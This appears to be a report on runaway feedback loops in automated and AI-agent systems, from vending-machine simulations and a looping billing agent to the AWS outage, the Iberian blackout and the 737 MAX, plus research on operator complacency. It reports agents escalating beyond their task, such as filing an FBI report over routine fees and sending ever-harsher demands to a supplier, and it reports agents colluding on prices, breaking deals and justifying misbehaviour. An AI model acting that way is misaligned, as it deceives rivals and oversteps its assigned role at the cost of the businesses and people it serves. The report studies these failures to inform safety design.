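| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
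| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more than twice as much money as the person, but two of its five runs lost money, and in the worst it sold nothing. Even in its best run, the agent ordered new goods when the machine ran low and overlooked the stock it already had in storage, a weakness also seen in the supply-chain experiments.

Most of the breakdowns began when the main agent misread the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. On the morning of that date, it treated the goods as delivered and told the second agent to stock the machine, although they might not arrive until later in the day. The second agent correctly reported that the items were not there. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the main agents started looking for someone to blame or a way to escalate.

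In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed after about 18 days, with most of its money unspent. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee. Because the business no longer existed according to the record, the agent took each charge for theft and reported a cybercrime to the FBI. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied that there was no business to run. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It sent a new demand every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In the worst o3-mini run, the agent made a similar misreading and then began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the software could not execute. It continued for about 1,300 messages.

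A few runs recovered. In one, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent had given up on its business, but it later reread an old email and noticed that the supplier had sent it after the failed attempt to stock the machine. The date contradicted the agent's own account, so the agent tried again and made some sales.

A full memory does not seem to explain the breakdowns. As the table shows, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales long after its memory filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped well before. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the memory filled up and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse than agents with less. The correlation is not conclusive, because it comes from nine averages of a few runs each, but it fits the results on planted errors, where the content of the history did harm beyond its length. A short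 memory does not necessarily remove a mistake either, because the agent may have restated the original misreading many times before it drops out after 30,000 tokens.

Newer models and a newer version of the test have since replaced these. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a successor that lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as suppliers who try to exploit the agent. In another version, several agents run competing machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a year of this competition with an average balance of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This is about five times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average, but the two scores are a poor measure of progress because the tests differ in length and rules.

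An average balance also cannot show whether an agent got stuck for a month and recovered, or whether one run in fifty still falls apart. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending operations at several sites, argues more generally that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some recent problems are of a different kind. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) criticizes Claude Fable 5 for misbehaving and finding ways to justify it, which would not show up as a loss of coherence.

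Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real shops, most prominently in Project Vend, which IntuitionLabs describes as a collaboration with the AI company Anthropic. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had by then installed seven machines in the offices of AI firms and related businesses. The agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers send them requests on Slack. When an agent asks for help with restocking, Andon Labs' staff may do the work for a fee. The real shops therefore have a person at the step where the simulated ones tended to go wrong. Someone who arrives to fill the machine and finds no boxes can tell the agent that the delivery is late.

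### Fifteen thousand attempts in an hour

With nothing to slow it down, an agent can do damage faster than a vending agent that sends one angry email a day. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes such a case. Pogorelec (2026) brought it to wider notice in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells it in more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

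A financial company assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts and let it read and change the billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value, a field that should have held data or a proper blank, and called a formatting tool to deal with the record. The tool failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. In less than an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, which cost about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions.

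Retrying can make up for a lost request, but it can't repair a corrupted record, so the thousandth attempt was no more likely to succeed than the second. The clients in the simulated server overload gave up after five retries, but this agent apparently had no such limit. It made more than four calls a second, too fast for anyone to review each one. A cap on calls would have cut the loop short, whereas spending controls tied to cloud budgets take effect only at invoice time (InfoQ, 2026).

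Churchill attributes the loop to an agent doing its job when nobody had defined when to stop. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what kept the loop going inside the agent. A record full of failed corrections may have made another attempt more likely, as in the adding task, or the agent may have had an instruction to persist.

### Agents that tune themselves

Some agents rewrite their own instructions to try to improve, which creates a loop similar to retraining but much faster. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with this by a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital. The group's software, Pythia, repeatedly revised the prompt a language model used to look for symptoms in clinical text. The group tested it on shortness of breath (present in 23% of cases), chest pain (12%) and brain fog after COVID (3%).

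Instead of steadily improving, the prompts' sensitivity, the share of real cases that the system finds, swung between 100% and zero from one revision to the next. The swings were worst for the rarest symptom. At one point the brain-fog prompt had an accuracy of 95% but found no cases. Per 1,000 patients, it would miss all 30 who had brain fog and raise 20 false alarms. A program that always answered "no" would miss the same 30 but raise no false alarms, for an accuracy of 97%.

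The researchers then added a guiding agent to watch the process and correct it. When the prompt became too cautious, the guide pushed for more detections, the next version raised too many false alarms, and the following correction went too far the other way. The swings grew because, as with the late thermometer, the gain was too high for the loop. A selector agent that reviewed all the versions at the end and picked the best one worked much better. Its choice beat expert-compiled word lists by 331% for brain fog and 7% for chest pain.

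CLAI concludes that it is better not to steer such a process at all. Three symptoms and one piece of software are weak evidence for such a broad rule, and smaller corrections are another option from control theory. The warning about accuracy applies even more strongly to plants, because dangerous faults are usually much rarer than 3%. A fault detector that tunes itself for overall accuracy could therefore learn to report nothing and still score very well.

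In a plant, choosing the best version after the trials would work only if the trials ran on archived data or in a simulation. On live equipment, a version that detects nothing could miss a real fault before a selector rejects it.

### Loops between agents

Large operations tend to divide work among several agents, so one agent's output becomes part of another's context. *A New Risk Profile for a New Kind of System*, an article from the risk consultancy Kroll, describes how an error can spread this way. Agent A acts on invented data, agent B takes A's output as its input, and by agent C or D the error has spread through several systems. The article doesn't measure how often this happens.

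A chain like that carries an error forward once, but it becomes a loop when the last agent's output gets back to the first. Suppose the maintenance agent at the pumping station mistakenly writes in a shared log that the meter on pump 12 is faulty. A scheduling agent reads the log and books a replacement, and a reporting agent writes in the daily summary that a faulty meter is due for replacement. The next morning, the maintenance agent reads the summary, where its own mistake now looks like independent confirmation. Rereading an outside record saved the Gemini agent in Vending-Bench, but that doesn't protect an agent when other agents derived the record from the original error.

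In Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the main agent, often asked the second agent what it had actually done, while other models generally gave an instruction and moved on. Sonnet performed best on average, which suggests that asking helps, but in its worst runs it misinterpreted truthful answers, so they were of little use.

Competing agents can affect each other without sharing any records. Vending Times reported that in the 2026 vending contest, GPT-5.6 Sol emailed its rivals to propose a minimum price and soon sold below it. Agents respond to each other's prices, so one price cut can prompt another. The agent bullwhip that Long and colleagues measured is stronger evidence that such interactions matter.

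### Which of these loops could occur in a plant

The vending and accounting failures would carry over most directly to a plant's business systems, where most language-model agents work. The tools there are much the same, and agents would be likely to misread information in similar ways. For example, an agent that treats an expected delivery date as proof of delivery could release a maintenance job before the parts are on site.

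Nearer the equipment, the risk of a loop depends largely on what the program puts into the context. In Honeywell's Experion Cognition, a language model writes procedures in advance and people check them, so no text loop runs while the plant is operating. An agent that receives only the current readings every five minutes has no old mistakes to copy, but it also has no record that it has already opened the same valve four times, which is the information it needed in the waxy exchanger case. Taking the valve history from the control system rather than from the agent's own account would avoid some of this trade-off.

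The error rates don't carry over to industrial plants, because Sinha and colleagues measured them on a toy task with models from 2025. A plant that uses a newer reasoning model with real instruments could do much better, or it could do worse if readings are ambiguous and alarms conflict. Speed carries over only in part. Software can send four commands a second to a valve that takes half a minute to travel, but the valve limits how fast the process can move, while a billing database has no such physical delay.

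Physical inertia also rules out the easiest remedy, which is to wait. Every agent that misread a delivery in Vending-Bench could have recovered by doing nothing until the afternoon, but an overheating vessel keeps getting hotter while the agent waits. Stopping is therefore safe only if the plant has a safe state and something other than the agent can bring it there.

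## What has gone wrong in practice, and how often?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and worked examples. The public record of real failures is uneven and includes both a one-sentence story about a drinks factory and a blackout that 49 experts investigated for ten months.

### Holiday labels at a drinks factory

In March 2026, CNBC reported that an AI system at a beverage maker had failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production. DigitalToday, a news site that retold the story, reported that the company ended up with hundreds of thousands of surplus units. DigitalToday did not name the company or the person who told the story, and did not report what kind of AI was involved, what the staff saw or how they stopped it.

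The loop may have worked like the stuck thermometer on the heat exchanger, with more production never changing the reading that triggered it. For example, a camera that counted finished cans by their labels may have stayed at zero after the labels changed, so the system kept ordering runs that the camera also missed. Alternatively, the system may have treated the unfamiliar labels as defects and kept ordering replacements for good cans.

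The size of the loss is plausible, because a fast canning line fills more than 1,000 cans a minute and could produce the whole surplus in one eight-hour shift. But this is an anecdote about an unnamed company, and nobody outside it can check the story. It is still the closest of the four cases here to an industrial agent running a factory.

### A cloud outage that outlasted its repair

Far more is known about the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 20 October 2025, because the company published a detailed timeline. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the trouble began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in the northern Virginia region. It started with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

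To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. AWS uses software to maintain these records because DynamoDB alone has hundreds of thousands of them. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect, so that the service can survive the loss of one copy. That night, two of the copies interfered with each other:

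1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It then started to apply the plan but fell far behind.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor, still relying on its original check, wrote its outdated plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main address.
4. The fast Enactor then ran its routine clean-up and deleted the outdated plan, which removed every address in it.

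Programs could no longer find DynamoDB. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to intervene by hand. They identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25.

Up to this point, two programs had collided once because one acted on stale information, but there was no runaway. The loop began after the repair, in the service that rents out virtual servers. A management program there holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it by checking in every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours when the database came back. The program then tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before it could finish them, and it queued further attempts. This was a metastable failure, like the one in the simulated server.

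Customers who tried to start a new server during this period got an "insufficient capacity" error. The physical machines were there, but without a lease they could not accept new work. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. Its engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 they throttled incoming work and began restarting the management program's hosts, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every machine had a lease again.

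The recovery then set off another loop. New servers went into service before their network settings had reached them, so some healthy equipment failed its health checks. The health-check system removed that equipment from service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching increased the system's load and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 by turning off the automatic failover.

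The outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours and ended at 2:20 p.m., about twelve hours after engineers had fixed the faulty DNS record. Some callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence, and some customers' data warehouses stayed unavailable until the following morning. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the fault.

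### Rising voltage in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe on the continent's power system in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Simple fixed settings were enough to drive the feedback loop without learning software.

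The voltage of an alternating-current grid depends on *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage was. When a plant generated less, it also absorbed less, and the voltage rose. If the voltage went too high, protective devices disconnected the plant, which then stopped absorbing reactive power altogether. This raised the voltage at other plants, and their protective devices disconnected them too.

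Spanish rules left little margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), the 400-kilovolt grid was allowed to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. Some disconnected at lower voltages because their owners had set the protection below the required level.

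In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two episodes of oscillation. Operators in Spain and France damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, while the voltage was low. The table gives the sequence from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's account.

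| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points, and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
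| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the grid has collapsed |

The loss at Badajoz came 19 seconds after the one at Granada, but the next group of plants followed within a second or two. At 12:32, about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected. The rest could have helped, but people had to switch it on by hand, and there wasn't time. According to pv magazine, operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators were supplying. They also could not see most small rooftop solar systems, some of which were disconnecting too.

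The automatic defences worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls, the usual sign of too little generation, but here the cause was high voltage. Portugal was without power for up to 12 hours and parts of Spain for up to 16. According to Digital Substation, the collapse cut off all the electricity the two countries were using, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal.

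This case complicates the argument for interlocks. Each protective device was in effect an interlock for one piece of equipment, but each disconnection pushed the remaining plants closer to their limits. The expert panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning machinery, which steadies the frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

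### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are an older example of software repeating a command because of one faulty sensor. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Boeing had given the aircraft a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to act when the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Two sensors measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high.

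MCAS therefore pushed the nose down. The pilots pressed a switch that moved the stabiliser back, and MCAS paused. Five seconds after they released the switch, the sensor still showed a high angle, so MCAS pushed again. Each push moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots had undone only 2 degrees of every full push, the remainder would have added up to another full push after five rounds. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off.

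The crew faced confusing warnings and readings. A stall warning shook the control column, the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes, and the alert for a mismatch between the two angle sensors did not work on this aircraft. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

The same aircraft had behaved in the same way the day before, with a different crew. Those pilots cut the electric power to the stabiliser motor, which ended the loop, and flew on to Jakarta using a hand wheel, but they did not record this in the maintenance log. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel. The flight data suggest that they switched the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

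Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the United States kept it grounded until November 2020. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, shuts off if they disagree, and pushes the nose down only once for each high reading. Any of these changes might have prevented the crashes, and none requires the software to model flight more accurately.

### Why there is no usable rate

The four cases show how such failures unfold but give little evidence of how common they are. Investigators and journalists wrote about them because they were large, deadly or odd. Calculating a rate requires a count of all failures, including small ones, and a measure of exposure, such as the hours that agents have spent in control.

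Aviation comes closest to having both a count of failures and a measure of exposure. Airlines count their flights, and investigators examine every fatal crash. After the Lion Air accident, the US aviation regulator could therefore estimate that an uncorrected MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Nobody collects comparable figures for factories or warehouses. The adoption surveys don't include operating hours, so they can't be used to measure exposure either.

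Failure counts are incomplete because most reporting schemes have a high threshold. The European rules for the power grid require an expert panel only for major incidents. AWS commits to publishing a report when an event has broad and significant customer impact, for example if a large share of a service's infrastructure fails. A drinks factory that makes too many cans would probably not appear in any official register. By contrast, the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco were on public streets, where anyone could see them.

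The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports that people submit, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the news automatically. Both are useful for finding examples, but their totals rise and fall with press attention. They also select incidents by whether AI was involved, not whether feedback was, so they might include a chatbot that gave one wrong answer and leave out the Iberian blackout, which involved a textbook reinforcing loop.

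Near misses would be more informative, since there are more of them and they reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. The panel on the Iberian blackout recommends that grid operators check every unexpected disconnection of a generator, even on ordinary days. A plant could similarly review every case in which an operator overrules an agent or an interlock stops it. But few companies have reason to publish such records, and unpublished records would improve safety at one site without helping anyone estimate how often these failures happen across the industry.

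Even where counts exist, a count of complaints can suggest a much worse period than a count of outages. Downdetector, which collects users' complaints about outages, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week ending 16 November 2026. That was the highest weekly total in a year, according to Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026). Yet the preceding 30 days contained only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

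### The outages of November 2026

That week also shows how easily people misidentify a cause. When email, flights and banking failed within days of each other, many people online blamed AI agents. On 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing.

Another explanation soon took over. AI models had found thousands of security flaws in software, and companies were hurrying to patch them before attackers could exploit them. According to Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026), Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said authorities believed the outages had occurred because companies were patching on a "much larger scale" than before. Forlini's *A failure of implementation* (2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors for this work, in addition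 to 3,000 internal staff.

The table compares the explanations for five of the outages. Its last column shows whether anyone had publicly linked each outage to a patch by 18 November.

| Organisation | What failed | Its own explanation | Specific link to patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email, for nearly a day | Two bugs, one of them three months old, with more traffic and less server capacity | None |
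| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Aircraft communications and radar data, with over 12,000 flights cancelled | A router fault, with a flood of traffic that destabilised old equipment | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | Transactions involving other banks | An internal software bug | Yes, from a senator's office |
| United Airlines | Several applications for pilots, for 30 minutes | A technology problem | None |
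| National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | None given | Yes, from a senator's office |

The two specific links come from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, who told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and "banking outages". Chase's account is compatible with this, because a patch can introduce a bug. The *Washington Sun* also reported that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same. Hurried patching is therefore a good explanation for some of the week's failures. For Microsoft and the FAA, the explanation rests on general statements by officials, and both organisations described other faults.

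Microsoft's outage most resembles the failures in this report. Walker describes a bug that, combined with heavier traffic and reduced capacity, overwhelmed the servers as they were recovering. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were a decades-old kind of cascading failure and had nothing to do with shipping AI-written code.

The phrase "caused by AI" adds to the confusion because it can mean that an AI system was operating the equipment, that it wrote faulty code, or that it found a flaw that people then patched badly. Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) attributes the outages to AI in its headline, but the article describes organisations that rushed out too many updates. An interlock on an agent would not have prevented that. More time for testing might have helped, although Cliff Steinhauer of the National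 Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that closing the holes before attackers find them will involve some disruption.

Accounts of a failure can also understate AI's role. Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including one that lasted six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" tied to changes made with the help of generative AI. Amazon replied that AI tools were directly involved in only one incident, and that the root cause was an engineer's action rather than faulty AI-written code. Amazon knows more about its systems than any outsider, but it also sells AI tools, which gives it a reason to play down their role. If an engineer acts on bad advice from a model, "human error" and "AI error" are both fair descriptions, so a database that allows only one cause per incident will leave out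 the other.

Establishing what caused a failure takes time. The panel on the Iberian blackout published its factual account after five months and its analysis of causes after almost eleven, and it found a combination of factors with no single root cause. Investigators of the Ethiopian crash had flight recorders and several years, but they still disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian authorities blamed electrical faults that dated from the aircraft's production, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. Headlines treated the explanations for what happened in November 2026 as settled when they were less than a week old.

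### Language-model agents in control of plants

There appear to be no publicly documented feedback-loop failures in which a language-model agent directly controlled a plant. The AWS, Iberian and Boeing cases involved conventional automation, and nobody has said what kind of AI the beverage maker used. The accounting agent that made 15,000 paid calls was a language-model agent stuck in a loop, but it was working on billing records.

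Warnings about such failures often fail to separate AI agents from ordinary automation. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro of the network equipment company Cisco imagines three agents that each act sensibly but together bring down a database in two minutes. One adds capacity, another removes it because it looks wasteful, and a third sends more traffic. Vaccaro writes that this type of failure is "already happening", but the three real incidents in the article, at AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare, all came from ordinary automation. The incidents do support the narrower point that components can each work correctly and still fail together.

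A count of zero failures is weak evidence of safety when few such agents are in operation. As a rule of thumb, if a system has run for T years without a failure, and failures occur at random with a constant probability, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/T a year (at 95% confidence). The reinforcement-learning agent on the ENEOS column has run for about four years, so even if it has never had a feedback-loop failure, that record alone cannot rule out a rate of about 0.75 a year, or one failure every 16 months.

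To show that such failures happen less than once a century, a company would need about 300 years of operation without one, for example from 100 similar units over three years. Those years would count only if the units stayed broadly the same. If the company introduced a new model or an unfamiliar feedstock, the earlier record might no longer apply.

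## Why is it hard for staff on site to understand what is happening?

In most of these incidents, people were on duty with working screens and still could not tell what was going wrong. Some information was missing. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS, and grid operators in Spain could not see how much reactive power the system lacked. But staff also lose track of automated equipment when every reading they need is on display. Most of the reasons are older than AI and apply to any controller that works well for long periods, but agents that learn from data or run on a language model add some new ones.

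### A fault behind a steady reading

A controller that works well also removes the signs of a fault. Suppose the heat exchanger is cooling ordinary oil from 100 °C to 60 °C with the water valve 40% open. Dirt builds up on the tubes, reducing the exchanger's cooling capacity each day by 1% of its clean value. The agent compensates by opening the valve further. More water made the deposit worse with the waxy oil, but here it is the right response. For simplicity, the table assumes that cooling is proportional to both the valve opening and the tubes' remaining capacity.

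| Day | Remaining capacity of the tubes | Valve opening | Temperature of the oil as it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 60 °C |
| 20 | 80% | 50% | 60 °C |
| 40 | 60% | 67% | 60 °C |
| 50 | 50% | 80% | 60 °C |
| 60 | 40% | 100% | 60 °C |
| 70 | 30% | 100% | 70 °C |

For 60 days the thermometer shows 60 °C, and an operator who checks it every hour has no reason to worry. On day 60 the valve reaches its limit, and the agent can no longer increase the cooling. After that, the oil leaves 1 °C hotter each day, and if it arrives 5 °C warmer one afternoon, it also leaves 5 °C warmer. An alarm set at 65 °C might not sound until day 65, five days after the agent ran out of spare cooling.

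Even someone who looks at the valve could misjudge the time left. At the pace of the first 20 days, the valve would take 120 days to open fully, but it opens faster as the tubes get dirtier and takes only 60.

A system may compensate for a growing disturbance until it has used up its capacity to adapt, and then performance collapses. Woods and Branlat call this pattern *decompensation* in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*. Bainbridge (1983) had already warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until the trend is beyond control.

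*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes aircraft autopilots that silently counteract the uneven lift caused by ice or engine trouble. The crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot is near its limit, and they must then take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. A human co-pilot would probably have mentioned that holding the course was taking more and more effort. An agent gives no such warning unless someone has built one in, which is why it is useful to monitor a controller's effort as well as its results.

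### Operators without practice

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants when computers were replacing manual control. She argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The rest includes rare, abnormal situations, so the operator has to handle the hardest cases without the practice that the easier ones used to provide.

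Without practice, operators first lose what Bainbridge calls the refinements of gain and timing. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. When readings arrive late, as in the earlier exchanger example, overly large corrections lead to a runaway. Someone who last moved the exchanger's valve by hand a year ago has to guess how large a correction to make while the plant is running abnormally. If the temperature then swings, it is hard to tell whether the fault or the operator's corrections caused it.

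Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to form. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an agent in an emergency has to act first and build that picture afterwards.

People are bad at watching an agent closely enough to stay aware of what it is doing. Bainbridge, drawing on research from the 1940s, says people can pay effective visual attention to a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

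If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, even a fully attentive operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. The first automated plants could rely on staff who had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge predicted that later generations would not have that experience. This prediction seems particularly relevant now. Anyone hired at the ENEOS plant since the model took over the column has had little chance to learn to run it by hand, although they have the same switch to turn the model off.

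Bainbridge suggests that operators take hands-on control for part of every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for those faults has to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because they give operators so little experience of trouble. More than 40 years later, CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly warn in their guidance on AI in plants that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. They recommend teaching staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

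### Automation surprises

Woods and Sarter studied airline pilots through surveys, incident reports and flight simulators. When pilots described trouble with the autopilot, they kept asking what it was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next. The researchers call these situations *automation surprises*. They are most likely when the automation acts without being instructed to immediately beforehand, the user doesn't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

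Crews generally discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays that showed the autopilot's status. This could leave little time to recover.

Many surprises involve *modes*, settings that determine what an input does. In 1992, an Air Inter Airbus hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the autopilot's other descent mode, the same digits on the dial meant 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast. Modes are harder to follow if the automation can switch between them itself, and pilots often failed to notice when it did.

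Suppose the agent on the exchanger has one mode for holding the temperature tightly and another for saving water, and it switches to the second when the plant is quiet. An operator who wants cooler oil lowers the setpoint from 60 °C to 58 °C. Nothing seems to happen, because the agent responds slowly in the water-saving mode. The operator is now part of a feedback loop but hasn't been told about its delay, so they try 55 °C and then 50 °C. When the plant gets busy an hour later, the agent switches back and cools the oil to 50 °C.

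Automation can surprise staff even when it is working correctly. When the ENEOS operators phoned to ask about stopping the AI, the column was running well. If staff hear often enough that the strange behaviour was fine, they have good reason to stop phoning, and they may then not phone when something is wrong.

More recent evidence suggests that adding automation makes the problem worse. Woods (2025), in *Risks Out-of-Control When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, presents findings by Rayo and colleagues, who re-examined 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some, one automated system hid the misbehaviour of another, or compensated for it until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Crews sometimes could not see changes in which system was controlling what. The sample contains only events that went wrong, so it can show how automation misleads people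 but not how often. A plant where one agent sets temperatures and another replaces suspect sensor readings could have the same problem.

### Complacency

People also check a system less often when it has worked well. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment on this in 1993. In a simplified flight simulation, 24 participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, and the participants were also supposed to notice these and step in.

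In one experiment, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Participants with constant automation detected only 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose automation varied. In a second experiment, participants whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the malfunctions that the automation missed. The low detection rate therefore came from combining constant automation with other work, which is normal in a control room.

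Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment in 2004 and again found that participants were poor at detecting automation failures when reliability was constant. Participants detected more failures when they were told the conditions under which the automation was more likely to fail. That is encouraging for plants, because if someone knows that an agent has never handled a particular feedstock, it is easy to tell the operators.

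It is less certain how far these results apply to professionals. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance, but that people did worse when the automation failed. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails.

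Failures were also far more frequent in the laboratory than they are in a plant. Even the better automation in the 1993 experiment missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas an industrial agent may run for months without an error. The 33% detection rate is therefore not an estimate for control rooms, where the rate could well be lower because people tend to miss rare events more often than common ones.

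Calling an operator who misses a failure "complacent" suggests laziness, which may be unfair. The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that a person who checks each gauge as often as its record justifies will still miss some failures. An operator with 40 loops should spend less time on one that has never gone wrong. Telling that operator to watch it more closely would only take attention away from another loop.

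### Alarm floods

Plants rely on alarms because nobody can watch everything. Alarms work well for a single fault, but a large disturbance can set off more than anyone can read. Engineers commonly call it an *alarm flood* when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm that morning had disrupted several units. Over the next few hours, liquid built up in a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The blast injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

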